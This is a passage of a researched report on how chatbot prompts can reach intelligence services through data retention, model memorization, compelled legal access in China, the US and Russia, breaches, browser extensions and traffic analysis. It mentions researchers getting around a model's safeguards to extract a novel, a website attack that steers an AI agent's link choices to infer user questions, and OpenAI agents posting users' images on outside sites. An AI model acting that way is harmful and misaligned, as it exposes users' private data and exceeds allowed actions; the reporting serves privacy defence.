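When someone in mainland China closes a Kimi account, Moonshot AI keeps registration data, behaviour records and other logs that laws such as the Cybersecurity Law require. Where deletion is technically difficult, its privacy policy allows it to keep storing the data as long as it stops other uses. Clearing your history at Google does not delete the copies sent to human reviewers, because Google has already unlinked them from your account.

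A court can override a deletion promise. The New York Times and other publishers, which are suing OpenAI for copyright infringement, argued that deleted chats might contain evidence, such as requests for ChatGPT to reproduce paywalled articles. OpenAI normally erased deleted chats within 30 days. On 13 May 2025, Ona Wang, a federal magistrate judge in New York, ordered the company to preserve all output logs that it would otherwise delete, even if a user had asked for the deletion or a privacy law required it.

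The order covered the free version of ChatGPT, its consumer subscriptions, the Team plan for small businesses and ordinary API customers. It did not affect the Enterprise and Edu plans, or API customers with zero data retention, whose prompts OpenAI did not store. OpenAI objected that the order conflicted with its privacy commitments, and said that only a small legal and security team could open the preserved data. The duty to preserve new chats ended on 26 September 2025, but OpenAI still had to keep much of the data it had already preserved.

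No government was seeking these chats, and preservation alone did not give the publishers access to them. But for more than four months, copies of chats that users had deleted could remain stored, where a later court order or a successful hacker might reach them. OpenAI had not planned this and could not have warned users in advance. A 30-day retention period is a company's intention, which an authority with legal power over the company can override.

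### Whether a model can give a prompt back

Training is a second way a prompt could leak. The provider selects chats, removes some identifying details and uses the text as examples for a new model. A program then repeatedly adjusts the model's weights to make it better at predicting the next word. Most adjustments capture patterns that many texts share, but sometimes the model learns a particular passage so well that it can reproduce it word for word. Researchers call this memorization, and they call getting the passage back out extraction.

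Removing identities before training helps, but companies differ in how much they promise. Microsoft told users that it removes names, phone numbers, addresses and similar details before training, and it was the only one of the six companies in King and colleagues to describe doing so for chats. DeepSeek promises more, saying that nobody could trace the text it uses for training back to a person. That promise is hard to keep, given how much the Rutgers researchers' model inferred from chats without any self-description. DeepSeek's privacy policy for European users also lists account data, location and cookies among the data it may use to improve its services and train its models, which is hard to reconcile with strict removal of identities.

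A typical extraction experiment gives a model the opening of a passage from its training data and checks whether the model continues it word for word. *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models* (Nicholas Carlini and colleagues, 2023) estimated that GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion weights, had memorized at least 1% of its training data. The share rose with the size of the model, the number of copies of a passage in the data and the length of the opening.

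More recent work has recovered nearly whole books. *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* (A. Feder Cooper and colleagues, 2025) found that Meta's Llama 3.1 70B had memorized a few famous books, including *Nineteen Eighty-Four*, almost entirely, but that the largest models had not memorized most of the books tested. In *Extracting books from production language models* (2026), Ahmed Ahmed and colleagues got around the safeguards of Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet and recovered about 96% of the first Harry Potter novel, nearly word for word. They recovered 4% from OpenAI's GPT-4.1.

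Famous novels are the easiest text to extract from a model because the internet contains many copies and quotations of them, while a private prompt normally appears only once. In *Deduplicating Training Data Mitigates Privacy Risks* (2022), Nikhil Kandpal, Eric Wallace and Colin Raffel found that a model generated a passage that appeared ten times in its training data about a thousand times as often as one that appeared once.

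Large language models have far too little capacity to store all their training text word for word. *How much do language models memorize?* (2025), by John Morris and colleagues, estimated that GPT-type models can store about 3.6 bits of information per weight. At that rate, a model with 70 billion weights could hold about 250 billion bits. Meta trained Llama 3.1 on roughly 15 trillion tokens, or word fragments, which leaves about one bit for every 60 tokens. A model of this kind therefore has to use most of its capacity for patterns that recur. The estimate comes from much smaller models, so this calculation is only a rough guide to large ones.

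Memorization is rare but possible, and a model can memorize an unusual string, such as a long password, more easily than an ordinary sentence. Companies may also use chats late in training, when they work with smaller sets of examples and may repeat them. In *Extracting alignment data in open models* (2025), Federico Barbero and colleagues recovered substantial amounts of data from these later stages, and found that a search for near-identical wording missed much of what the models reproduced. Prompts can also contain repeated text. If 200 engineers paste the same source code file into a chatbot every week, and their employer has not opted out, the provider may train on thousands of copies.

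An intelligence service would still find a stored log much more useful than a model trained on it. An analyst can search the log for a name and read the complete conversation, with its date and the user's account details. Extracting text from the model requires guessing how a passage begins and trying many variations. The model will also produce convincing text that nobody wrote. The researchers who extracted novels could check the output against a printed copy, but an analyst looking for an unknown document has nothing to check it against.

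A provider can erase a conversation from its logs, but it has no reliable way to remove that conversation from a model it has already trained. Moonshot AI promises to leave both old and new chats out of its training data after a user opts out, but this does not change models already in use. If the developer has published the weights, as DeepSeek and Moonshot do, anyone can try to extract the text without the provider's cooperation, and nobody can recall the downloaded copies of the weights.

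## How a state can demand prompts by law

A state can use legal powers to make a provider hand over data, such as stored chat logs, or help collect it. This is called compelled access. China, the United States and Russia all have such powers, but their laws differ in whose approval an agency needs, whether the provider can refuse or tell the user, and what protection foreigners have.

### Four Chinese laws

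Article 7 of the *National Intelligence Law of the People's Republic of China* (National People's Congress, 2017) obliges every organisation and citizen to assist state intelligence work "in accordance with the law" and to keep secret what they know of it. Article 14 lets the intelligence agencies (the state security service and the intelligence arms of the police and the military) require "necessary support, assistance and cooperation". Under Article 16, their officers may also question people and consult or take files, once they have approval and the right papers. Anyone who obstructs them risks up to 15 days' detention or criminal prosecution.

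On paper, the law requires agencies to respect human rights, stay within their powers and not disclose personal information, and it allows anyone to complain about abuses to "the relevant authorities". But the company has a duty of secrecy, so a foreign user would probably never learn that there was anything to complain about.

Three other laws give the police and the state security service similar powers:

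- The Cybersecurity Law of 2016 requires companies that run networks to give them technical support when they protect national security or investigate crimes.
- Article 35 of the Data Security Law of 2021 requires companies to cooperate when they collect data for the same purposes. A company that refuses faces a fine of up to 500,000 yuan, about $70,000.
- The Counter-Espionage Law, which China revised in 2023, lets state security officers consult and collect documents and data with the approval of a senior official of their own service.

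NCSC (2023), the US government's counterintelligence centre, warned that China's revised Counter-Espionage Law expands the definition of espionage from state secrets to any documents or data related to national security interests, a phrase the law does not define. Under a Chinese rule quoted in The Strategist's *Huawei and the ambiguity of China’s intelligence and counter-espionage laws*, refusing to give counter-espionage officers legally required help counts as deliberate obstruction.

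None of the four laws requires a judge to approve a demand. The Data Security Law calls for "strict approval procedures", but the state's own agencies give the approval.

The Data Security Law also restricts what companies may give to foreign courts and police, according to the Chinese law firm Global Law Office (2021). A French judge would need Beijing's permission to get a French suspect's chats from DeepSeek's servers, but a Chinese security officer could get them without involving France.

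### How much depends on Article 7

Western governments and researchers usually cite Article 7 as proof that Chinese companies must hand over whatever the state wants. The Jamestown Foundation (2024), an American research group, reads it as a ban on withholding data from the intelligence agencies. *Beijing's New National Intelligence Law* (Tanner, 2017) describes the law's security obligations as "ill-defined and open-ended".

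Jeremy Daum of Yale Law School reads the article more narrowly. In the 2024 essay *What China's National Intelligence Law Says, and Why It Doesn't Matter*, Daum objects to both the common reading and the weight people put on it. According to The Wire China, Daum founded the translation site China Law Translate and worked in China for many years.

The text partly supports the narrow reading. Article 7 is in the chapter of general principles and has no procedure or penalty of its own. It requires help only "in accordance with the law", which suggests an agency needs some other legal basis for each demand. Article 14 limits the help to what is "necessary". Article 11, on what the agencies should collect, focuses on foreign-backed acts that endanger China. An ordinary foreigner's chats with DeepSeek would not obviously qualify.

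Other articles support the broad reading. Article 2 lists economic and social development among the interests that intelligence work protects, and Article 10 lets the agencies work at home and abroad. The law does not specify who decides what is "necessary". In practice the agency would decide, because the law gives the company no way to object in court.

Lawyers had much the same argument over Huawei, the Chinese telecoms equipment maker. The company commissioned an opinion from Zhong Lun, a Chinese law firm, to dispel fears that it had to help with spying, the Financial Times reported. Sinopsis' *Lawfare by proxy* questions the firm's independence, noting that its managing partner was also a deputy Party secretary. Huawei also cited a review by the London firm Clifford Chance, but the review came with a disclaimer that it was not a legal opinion on Chinese law. Donald Clarke, a law professor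 at George Washington University, concluded that China could still force Huawei to build a backdoor, according to Wccftech's *US Legal Expert*.

The dispute over Article 7 matters less for chatbot prompts than its prominence suggests. Even if Daum is right, the Data Security Law separately requires companies to cooperate when the security services collect data, and that requirement fits chat logs better than anything in Article 7. The state's power over companies also predates these laws. The Government of Canada's *China's intelligence law and the country's future intelligence competitions* describes the 2017 law as codifying existing practice. Rao (2025), in *Signaling Through National Security Lawmaking*, argues that Beijing legislates anyway to send signals.

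Companies do not always obey requests, even where courts are weak. In 2019 the Financial Times reported that Alibaba and Tencent had refused to give their customers' loan data to a credit-scoring company backed by China's central bank. Large companies can evidently bargain with a financial regulator. Refusing the Ministry of State Security would be much riskier, and there is no public case of a Chinese chatbot company trying it.

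### Warrants and letters in the United States

American police and prosecutors normally need a warrant to get the content of someone's chats. To obtain one, an agent must swear to facts that convince a judge the records probably contain evidence of a crime. Basic account details, such as a name and payment method, require only a subpoena, which can be issued without a judge's approval. The provider can challenge a demand in court, and can tell the user about it unless a judge has forbidden the disclosure.

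These rules protect foreigners too, so a prosecutor needs the same kind of warrant for a Spaniard's ChatGPT history as for a Texan's. The CLOUD Act of 2018, which created the rule on data stored abroad that troubled the French senators, kept that requirement. It lets a provider ask a court to cancel a demand for a foreigner's data when complying would break another country's law, but only if that country has a data-sharing agreement with the United States, as Britain and Australia do.

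In October 2025 Thomas Brewster of Forbes reported the first known warrant requiring OpenAI to identify a user from their prompts. Homeland Security agents were looking for the person who ran a group of child abuse websites. The suspect had told an undercover agent about using ChatGPT and had shared some harmless prompts, including one about Sherlock Holmes meeting a character from *Star Trek*. The warrant ordered OpenAI to hand over details of the user who had typed them, including other conversations, names, addresses and payment data. OpenAI supplied a spreadsheet, although by then the agents had identified their suspect by other means.

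This demand was for the identity of whoever wrote a known text, whereas most demands are for the writings of someone already identified by name or email address. An intelligence service that found a distinctive sentence in a leaked document could make the same kind of demand. Even a user who had registered under a false name might be identifiable if they had paid with a real card.

Known demands for ChatGPT records are few for a service with hundreds of millions of users, though the number roughly doubled in six months. Forbes counted 71 in the second half of 2024, affecting 132 accounts. OpenAI's report for the first half of 2025 lists 119 requests for account information, 26 for content and one emergency request.

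Transparency reports reveal little about intelligence work, because US federal law allows companies to publish the number of national security demands they receive only in broad bands. A company that reports "0 to 249" for a half-year may have received none or more than two hundred.

The FBI can demand information with a national security letter, which does not need a judge's approval. The information must be relevant to a counterterrorism or counterintelligence investigation. The FBI can get account details and records of who contacted whom from a communications company, but not the content of messages. The letter usually forbids the company to tell the user, though the company can contest both the demand and the secrecy in court. The FBI issued between about 8,900 and 11,200 letters a year from 2023 to 2025, according to the *Annual Statistical Transparency Report* (2026) from the Office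 of the Director of National Intelligence. A letter could show that a diplomat has an account with an American chatbot, but the FBI would need another legal power to read the chats.

### Section 702 and the foreigner abroad

That power is usually Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act (FISA), the most important American surveillance law for people abroad who use American services. It applies only to foreigners whom the government reasonably believes to be outside the United States.

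Once a year, the Attorney General and the Director of National Intelligence send the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court a certification, which describes the kinds of intelligence they want and the rules for choosing targets. The court reviews it in secret. If the court approves, the agencies pick individual targets without involving a judge. They choose a "selector", such as an email address, and record in writing why its user is probably a foreigner abroad who has, or will send or receive, foreign intelligence. A provider that has received an order, called a directive, must then turn over the communications.

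The court has approved certifications on terrorism, weapons of mass destruction, drugs and, most broadly, foreign governments and related entities. A trade official in Brussels could therefore be a target because of the job, without being suspected of spying or any crime. ODNI estimates there were 349,823 targets in 2025, a fifth more than in 2024.

The public does not know whether any chatbot provider has received a directive, and ODNI does not break down its count by type of service. The law probably covers chatbot providers, because it applies to companies that store or process data for the public. Goitein (2026), of the advocacy group the Brennan Center for Justice, testified that a 2024 amendment extended it to "a dizzying range of U.S. companies and organizations". If the law does cover chatbot providers, the email address on a ChatGPT account could serve as a selector.

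A provider can challenge a directive before the FISA court but cannot ignore it. The Brennan Center's *Section 702 Surveillance Will Continue Until March 2027* (2026) puts the fine for ignoring one at $250,000 a day or more. Yahoo refused a directive in 2008 under an earlier version of the law, and the court ordered it to comply.

Section 702 expired on 12 June 2026, but collection continues. The law keeps existing orders and directives in force until their own expiry dates, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Impact of FISA Section 702’s Repeal* (2026). The court had approved a new one-year certification in March, which lasts until 17 March 2027 according to the Brennan Center.

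Some members of Congress doubted that companies would keep cooperating. The Washington Times (2026) quoted Senator Mark Warner's warning that phone companies and "the Googles" would stop cooperating without the law's protection against lawsuits. Representative Jim Himes said that no court had tested the theory that the certification was enough. The Yahoo case largely resolves Himes's objection, although it concerned the earlier law's wording. The protection against lawsuits continues for existing directives, which weakens Warner's point.

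Himes and Warner, both Democrats, then pushed to renew the power before the newly elected Congress takes office, Sledge reported in November in *Establishment Dems Want to Renew Trump’s Domestic Spy Powers Before New Congress* (2026). Senator Ron Wyden and others want to require agencies to get a warrant before searching the collected data for Americans' communications. *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026) points out that this reform would not protect users outside the United States, whose data the agencies could still search without a warrant.

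If Congress does nothing and the certification expires, the government would generally have to convince the court that each target was probably a foreign power or its agent. In 2025, it targeted only 557 foreigners under FISA powers that require such individual orders. It could not easily move 349,823 targets to that procedure. Two senior Republican senators, Tom Cotton and Chuck Grassley, have asked the administration to draft an executive order to fill the gap if necessary.

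Foreigners do have some protection. A 2022 executive order requires American agencies to apply privacy safeguards to people of any nationality, and lets people from approved countries seek binding review of their complaints. The order was partly a response to European limits on sending data to America. However, a president can revoke it without approval from Congress.

### Russia

Russia gives the provider even less of a role. Under its surveillance system, SORM, communications companies must install equipment that lets the Federal Security Service (FSB) collect traffic directly. The law requires a court order, but the European Court of Human Rights found in *Roman Zakharov v. Russia* (2015) that officers did not have to show the order to the company, so the company could not check whether one existed.

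A 2016 package of Russian laws required online messaging services to keep the content of messages for up to six months and to give the FSB, Russia's security service, what it needed to decrypt them. A Russian court fined the messaging app Telegram in 2017 for refusing. In *Podchasov v. Russia* (2024), the European Court of Human Rights held that these duties violated the right to privacy, but Russia had left the court's jurisdiction in 2022. The rules apply to services that handle users' electronic messages, so they could easily cover a Russian chatbot.

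### A Singapore company in front of a Beijing one

IAPS argues that Chinese authorities could demand data from the Singapore company that provides Kimi, Moonshot's chatbot, because Article 7 gives them power over Chinese companies' subsidiaries. When IAPS examined the privacy policy for kimi.com in early 2026, the policy named the provider as Moonshot AI Pte. Ltd., which was registered in Singapore in July 2023, four months after Moonshot was founded in Beijing. IAPS calls Moonshot's corporate structure opaque and does not trace who owns the Singapore company.

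The legal argument is less certain than IAPS suggests, because the National Intelligence Law does not mention subsidiaries. Other Chinese laws clearly extend abroad. Carlsson (2025) notes in *Kinas underrättelselag*, a Swedish study of the intelligence law, that several of China's security laws can apply outside the country, and the Jamestown Foundation adds that the Data Security Law covers overseas subsidiaries. Beijing's public position is more modest. Zhang Yesui, then a vice-minister of foreign affairs, said during the Huawei dispute that China asks its companies to "strictly abide by local laws" abroad. A manager in Singapore could cite that statement when refusing a demand.

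Beijing would seldom need to settle the point, because Moonshot stores foreign users' data in mainland China and the authorities can go to whoever runs the servers. The policy that IAPS read also allowed the Singapore company to share user information with affiliates for "internal administration", a term it did not define. If an engineer in Beijing can open a log, the authorities can order the engineer to copy it. Ireland's data regulator fined TikTok in 2025 in a case that involved this kind of remote access.

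A Singapore subsidiary would be a real obstacle to Chinese authorities only if it kept the logs outside China and nobody in China could open them. Even then, the authorities could pressure the people who run the Beijing company, who might persuade or order the subsidiary to hand over the logs. Singapore's authorities can also demand data from a company registered there, so a user may be exposed to two states.

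NCSC warns that Chinese law may also compel the local Chinese employees of American companies with offices in China to assist in intelligence work. Some governments demand that servers be located in their country and also be run by local companies. Chander (2026) calls this "data localization squared" in *The National Security Internet*.

### Whether Chinese and American access differ in kind

The table compares the main powers as they apply to a chatbot provider.

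| Power | Who can ask, and for what | Who approves | What the provider can do | Position of a foreigner abroad |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese security laws | Police and intelligence agencies, for data, files or technical help | Officials within the agencies | Must cooperate and keep intelligence work secret | Can complain to the authorities, if they find out |
| US warrant | Police and prosecutors, for chats and account data | A judge, for each demand | Can go to court, and can tell the user unless a judge forbids it | Same warrant rule as for Americans |
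| US national security letter | FBI, for account and contact records | An FBI official | Can go to court, but usually cannot tell the user | No judge involved beforehand |
| Section 702 (expired, but existing orders run on) | Intelligence agencies, for communications | A secret court, for the yearly program but not each target | Can go to the secret court, but cannot tell the user | The only people it may target; some can seek a review |
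| Russian surveillance laws | FSB, for messages, metadata and decryption keys | A court, but the provider need not see the order | Little, since the FSB can collect directly | No European court since 2022 |

Those who see a difference in kind between American and Chinese demands for data point to independent courts. CSIS argues that Beijing can reach DeepSeek's data without the legal process that a rule-of-law country would require. American judges sometimes refuse the government. In January 2025 the FISA court rejected an FBI request to use a classified surveillance technique because the bureau had not shown probable cause, and the government published the decision that July. A judge also heard Yahoo's case, though the company lost. Congress let a major surveillance power expire while senators argued about it in public, and there is no known Chinese equivalent of any of these events.

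The argument that the difference is only one of degree is strongest for a foreign official who uses an American chatbot, because both states can read that person's log in secret and the company will probably comply. In the United States, no judge reviews the official's case before an agency selects their email address. The provider cannot warn them, and it faces heavy fines if it refuses to comply. Their strongest safeguard is an executive order, and the warrant that reformers in Washington want would not cover them.

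Courts, publication and open argument make the two systems fundamentally different, but these safeguards mostly benefit Americans. Foreigners get some protection too, because American agencies must record a reason for each target and a court can punish abuse of the program. These rules make careless or personal misuse less likely, but they would not stop an agency with a legitimate interest in trade negotiations from obtaining a negotiator's prompts.

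No one can compare how often the United States and China use these powers, because the United States publishes a count of its Section 702 targets and China publishes nothing similar. The United States has the longer public record of surveillance because it discloses more.

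## How prompts leak without the provider's cooperation

An intelligence service can also get prompts without making any legal demand. Companies leave logs unprotected, hackers steal them, and users publish their own chats by mistake. Even a chat that stays private leaves traces in network traffic, and an agent leaves more traces on the websites and tools it uses.

### Open databases and stolen logs

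In January 2025, as DeepSeek's app was becoming popular, researchers at the cloud security company Wiz checked DeepSeek's public systems for weaknesses. Within minutes they found a database that anyone on the internet could open without a password. It held more than a million log entries dating back to 6 January, including users' chats in plain text and secret keys to DeepSeek's systems. Wiz told DeepSeek, which promptly closed the database.

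One chat can produce many log entries, so the number of exposed conversations may have been far below a million. Wiz did not report whether anyone else had found the database first. Anyone who found it could have read the chats without help from DeepSeek or the Chinese government.

American companies have had similar failures. In November 2025 OpenAI disclosed that an attacker had stolen data about its API customers from Mixpanel, an analytics contractor. The stolen records contained names, email addresses and approximate locations, but no prompts.

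In September 2026, OpenAI disclosed that agents in its internal training and testing systems had posted images from ChatGPT users' prompts on outside hosting sites. Mills (2026), in *OpenAI agents posted user images online, disclose dozens of third party incidents*, reports 53 instances, all involving users who had not opted out of training. The links were unlisted, and OpenAI got most of the images taken down. According to The Brussels Times' *OpenAI admits to posting ChatGPT users' photos online* (2026), the images had passed through a filter meant to disconnect them from their owners, but OpenAI did not say what they showed.

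Prompts can also leak from companies that run models behind other businesses' apps, such as the American company Fireworks AI. *Fireworks AI Breach Exposes Notion AI Chat Transcripts* (Ofonagoro, 2026) reports that in November 2026 the company disclosed its second security incident, which exposed customer data and some chats from the AI assistant in the note-taking app Notion. A month earlier, the news site Cybernews found an open storage folder belonging to 302.ai, which offers access to many companies' models. The folder contained 17.6 million files, including more than 144,000 chat logs with personal information, according to *AI Data Leak Exposes 22.7TB of Files* (Tech Times UK, 2026), though nobody confirmed that a malicious outsider had opened it. *302.ai Data Leak Exposes Private Chats and 17.6M Files* (Abdullahi, 2026) adds that the files included business documents.

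These cases were discovered by chance. *Three breaches, endless leaks* (Moore, 2026) describes a more systematic search. From July to November 2026, a team at the security company Dragos sent about two million prompts to widely used AI services, each containing a fake secret, such as a password or the key to an empty cloud account. The team sent each secret to only one provider, so any attempt to use it showed which provider it had leaked from (Faisal, 2026, *Researcher Planted 2 Million Fake Secrets in AI Prompts*).

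Hackers broke into at least three providers. None of the three knew until Dragos told them, although the earliest break-in was in mid-July, according to Cornelißen (2026), in *Dragos*. Intermediaries also read prompts and passed them on, including some sent with a request for zero data retention. On 22 November OpenRouter, a service that forwards prompts to many providers, dropped three of them and stopped listing 125 connections as zero-retention.

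Dragos sells security products, but its method is hard to fault, because nobody could have used a secret without seeing the prompt or a copy of it. However, the method only detects thieves who try the passwords they steal, so it is likely to miss an intelligence service that copied the prompts without using the passwords.

### Stolen accounts, public links and browser extensions

A hacker who can get into a user's account does not need to break into the provider. The security company SOCRadar found logins for AI services from some 80,000 organisations in data stolen by malware (Antipov, 2026, *ChatGPT стал корпоративной утечкой*). Changing the password does not always end a session that the intruder has already opened.

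Flaws in a chatbot's website can also expose prompts. In October 2026 researchers at Parameter Labs told OpenAI about a flaw that could have exposed all of a user's private chats if the user opened a malicious shared conversation while logged in. InternetUA's *ChatGPT міг злити приватні чати через одне посилання* (2026) reports that OpenAI fixed the flaw eight days later and that the researchers had tested it only on their own test accounts.

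Users have also published chats without meaning to. ChatGPT lets people create a link to a conversation, and in 2025 it offered a checkbox that made the linked chat visible to search engines. In July Fast Company found nearly 4,500 such chats through Google, some about mental health and other private matters. OpenAI withdrew the option within a day or so, but 404 Media later reported that a researcher had collected nearly 100,000 shared chats. In August Forbes found that Google had indexed more than 370,000 conversations with xAI's chatbot Grok. Grok's share button had published them without warning users that search engines could find them, and some included uploaded spreadsheets and other documents. These leaks affected only chats that someone had chosen to share.

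Browser extensions, which are small programs added to a browser, can copy every chat. They often have permission to read the pages a user visits, so they see conversations after the browser has decrypted them. In December 2025 the security company Koi reported that Urban VPN Proxy, a free privacy tool with about six million users, had been copying prompts and answers since July. It collected them from ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini, DeepSeek and several other chatbots, even when the user had switched it off. The extension's privacy policy disclosed that the company shared data with an affiliated data broker. Koi put the number of users at about eight million when it included the same publisher's other extensions.

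The same month, another security company, OX, found two extensions with about 900,000 users that sent ChatGPT and DeepSeek conversations to an outside server every half hour. For an intelligence service, such collections have an advantage over one provider's log because they cover chatbots from several providers and often the user's browsing as well. Neither security company reported that a state had obtained the data.

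### What encrypted traffic reveals

Network encryption hides the words of a chatbot's answer better than it hides the size and timing of the data sent. A chatbot usually sends its answer in pieces, often one word or part of a word at a time, as the model produces it. Encryption scrambles each piece but hardly changes its size, so someone watching the connection sees a long series of sizes and pauses that varies with what the answer says.

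In 2024 Roy Weiss and colleagues reconstructed 27% of an assistant's answers and inferred the topic of 53% from the sizes of the pieces in which the answers were sent, according to *Detecting Shadow AI* (2026). Some companies responded by adding random filler to each piece. Others already sent several words at a time, which also hides the length of each word.

*Whisper Leak* (McDonald and Bar Or, 2025) tested whether an eavesdropper could recognise the topic of an encrypted chat. The two Microsoft researchers wrote 100 versions of a question about one sensitive topic, the legality of money laundering. They put these to 28 models from American, Chinese and French companies, mixed with 11,716 unrelated questions from Quora. They trained classifiers to pick out the money-laundering chats using only the size and timing of the encrypted answers, and tested them on phrasings the classifiers had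 not seen.

A classifier's score is high only if it finds most of the target chats and raises few false alarms. Guessing would score about 50%. For 17 of the 28 models, the best classifier scored above 97%. Chats with the models from Google and Amazon were harder to classify, with scores between 71% and 84%. The country of the server made almost no difference. For DeepSeek's R1 model, the score was 99.4% on DeepSeek's own servers and 99.9% on Microsoft's.

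Real eavesdroppers would be looking for much rarer chats, so McDonald and Bar Or estimated how well a classifier would work if only one chat in about 10,000 concerned money laundering. For 17 models, they projected that it could catch a fifth of those chats with no false alarms. Microsoft's *Whisper Leak* (2025) concludes that a government or internet company could "reliably identify" people who ask about a monitored subject.

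That conclusion relies heavily on a small sample. A single false alarm among the 11,716 unrelated questions would have cut the projected precision (the share of flagged chats that are about the topic) from 100% to 19% or less. The test also covered one narrow subject and used single questions rather than long conversations. Real traffic is more varied, which would make eavesdropping harder. However, the classifiers improved with more data, and a state could collect far more than two researchers did.

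OpenAI and xAI fixed the problem in August 2025, Mistral in September and Microsoft in October. Some other providers declined to fix it, and several never replied. McDonald and Bar Or do not name them, but DeepSeek and Alibaba are not on their list of companies with fixes.

OpenAI's fix, which Microsoft copied, adds random text of varying length to each piece. On one Microsoft-hosted model, it lowered the score from 97.5% to 92.9%. This drop matters more than its size suggests, because another test of the same model before the fixes scored a similar 93.4%, and at that level a classifier set to catch a tenth of the target chats would have been wrong about 98% of the chats it flagged in the 10,000-to-one projection. Microsoft no longer considers the attack a practical risk on its protected services. According to iTnews' *AI providers plug metadata leak that exposed encrypted chat topics*, there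 was no sign that anyone had used the method outside the laboratory when Microsoft published the study.

Later work suggests that traffic still reveals the general kind of request. Pouryousef, Lopez and colleagues (2026), in *A Large-Scale Benchmark and Risk Assessment of Traffic Analysis Attacks*, sorted encrypted chats into six categories, such as coding, mathematics and summarising, and were right 76.7% of the time, against about 17% for guessing. They also identified, with 97.7% accuracy, which of ten models had answered. But they used only ten prompts per category, repeated many times, and ran the models on their own server, so the results do not measure how well commercial providers' fixes work. Knowing that someone is asking for code is also much less useful than knowing what the code is for.

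### From an agent's traffic to a job

Agents produce more distinctive traffic than chatbots. An agent that searches the web sends a burst of data, pauses, then sends a summary, while one that draws pictures ends with a large file. Zhang, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Exposing LLM User Privacy via Traffic Fingerprint Analysis*, trained a classifier on such patterns. It identified which of 50 specialised agents a person was using, with an F1 score of 0.87.

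The team, from Tsinghua University and the Chinese company Ant Group, then tried to infer users' occupations from the agents they used. Someone who often consults a diagnosis agent, for example, is more likely to be a doctor. The researchers sorted occupations into 12 broad groups, and their system guessed three for each user. For 3,306 simulated users in occupations that make heavy use of AI, one of the three guesses was right 73.9% of the time. Three random guesses would succeed 25% of the time. When the team included all occupations, the system's success rate fell to 58.9%.

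A trial with 49 real people gave 69.1%. The researchers worked from these people's preferences among agents, so the trial tested the step from agents to jobs more than the eavesdropping. Learning someone's broad occupational group is also of limited value, since an intelligence service can often find a person's job on LinkedIn. The method would be more useful against someone who hides their job, but only if the eavesdropper could follow that person's traffic long enough to see them use several agents.

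### What tools and websites learn from an agent

An agent that books a trip may send a hotel's address to a map service and the travel dates to an airline's site. The operators of those services see the agent's requests but not the user's conversation with it.

In *How Much Can Tool Calls Reveal About You?* (2026), Duan, Liu and colleagues measured how much such requests reveal. They invented 1,000 people with 17 attributes each, and had an agent use real tools from 25 servers to carry out four tasks for each person, in travel, health, shopping and career learning. A language model that saw only the requests and the tools' replies then made a guess at each of the 17 attributes.

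It got 26% right, compared with 18% for a model that saw nothing about the person. Four of the attributes were names and other exact identifiers, for which only 35 of 16,000 guesses were correct. Without them, the success rate was about 34%, compared with about 23% for blind guessing. It did best on citizenship (58%) and religion (50%), which many people would rather keep from a foreign state.

Operators that saw only the calls to their own server got 24% of all attributes right, nearly as many as one that saw the whole task. An observer who could link all four tasks to the same person got 33% right. Most of the information came from the content of the requests. The names and order of the tools alone were less useful than blind guessing. A tool operator could learn something about a user from one task, but a company that handles all of an agent's requests could learn more. The people were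 synthetic, so the numbers may not hold for real users.

*Actions Speak Louder than Words* (Liang, Deng and colleagues, 2026) tested a website that actively tries to find out what an AI agent is working on. The site offers the agent links on different subjects, and each choice narrows down what the user wanted to know. The agent never sends the user's question, so filters that look for private data in outgoing messages find nothing.

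The researchers tried this on four agents, with 500 questions from the website Stack Exchange and 378 turns of conversation from 26 personas. They recovered the main ideas of a question with an average F1 of 0.89 and a persona's attributes and interests with an F1 of 0.80. Four existing defences made almost no difference, but a new one they designed cut both figures to 0.39. It has the agent download the same set of pages whatever the user asks, then choose among them on its own computer, where the choice is hidden from the website.

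These results are much stronger than those of Duan and colleagues, partly because the attacker uses the website to actively ask the agent for information and partly because the attacker's task is easier. The attacker has to work out a question that the agent is researching at that moment, while the tool operators in the Duan study had to infer facts that were often unrelated to the agent's task. The attacker must also get a link onto a page that the agent reads. An intelligence service could do that on a specialist website popular with a group such as naval engineers, but it would not know which engineer had sent the agent unless something else identified them.

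### Where the provider's nationality matters

Break-ins, careless storage, chats indexed by search engines and browser extensions that collect chats affect both Chinese and American services. A US official who switches from DeepSeek to ChatGPT avoids Chinese legal demands on the provider, but a Chinese intelligence service could still steal the official's chats by hacking a company that holds them, or buy them from an extension's operator. The risk of these leaks depends on how well each company protects its data and what the user has installed.

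Traffic analysis requires being able to watch the connection. It is most useful to a state that cannot demand the provider's logs. For example, a host state could analyze the traffic when a visiting diplomat uses a chatbot from home over local hotel and phone networks. Using a provider from home does not protect the diplomat unless that provider disguises the traffic.

When a chatbot acts as an agent, the nationality of the other companies it contacts matters too. A German user may choose a German provider whose agent sends requests to an American map service and a Chinese shopping site. Each of those companies receives only part of the task, but its own government may be able to demand that part.

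## What an intelligence service could do with prompts, and whether any has

A state that obtains prompts, by law or by theft, could use them for at least five intelligence tasks, each of which depends on a different kind of prompt. No public evidence confirms that a Chinese agency has used foreigners' chatbot prompts for any of these tasks. There is good evidence that people who work for governments reveal secrets to chatbots, but most of it comes from American companies that read what Chinese users had typed.

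### What different prompts are good for

An officer who recruits spies looks for people who have access to secrets and a reason to share them. A request to shorten a briefing for a deputy minister reveals that the user has access, and a question about gambling debts or a third draft of a complaint about a missed promotion reveals a possible reason. A long chat history would also help the officer judge how long a grudge had lasted, and it might contain material for blackmail.

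People probably based in mainland China have used ChatGPT to look for Americans to approach. According to CyberScoop, they asked about "U.S. persons, forums and federal building locations" and drafted emails from a supposed Hong Kong consultancy. ChatGPT gave them public information, such as how federal employees are distributed among the states. They may have been ordinary fraudsters, though intelligence services also use fake consultancies to make a first approach. Unlike public sources, chat logs might have shown them which of those employees were short of money.

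Many small questions can also reveal a secret program. In *An Emerging Risk*, the US Army strategist Clay Johnson argues that officers' prompts add up to a "cognitive fingerprint" of how the American military thinks. He imagines a military college student who asks a chatbot for an essay on how China would respond to an exercise to resupply the Second Thomas Shoal, a disputed reef in the South China Sea. The student's follow-up questions would show what worried him or her. Johnson warns that giving the whole department a protected chatbot puts all these fingerprints in one place. He offers no case of anyone collecting them, and a student's essay may reflect the assignment more than any military plan.

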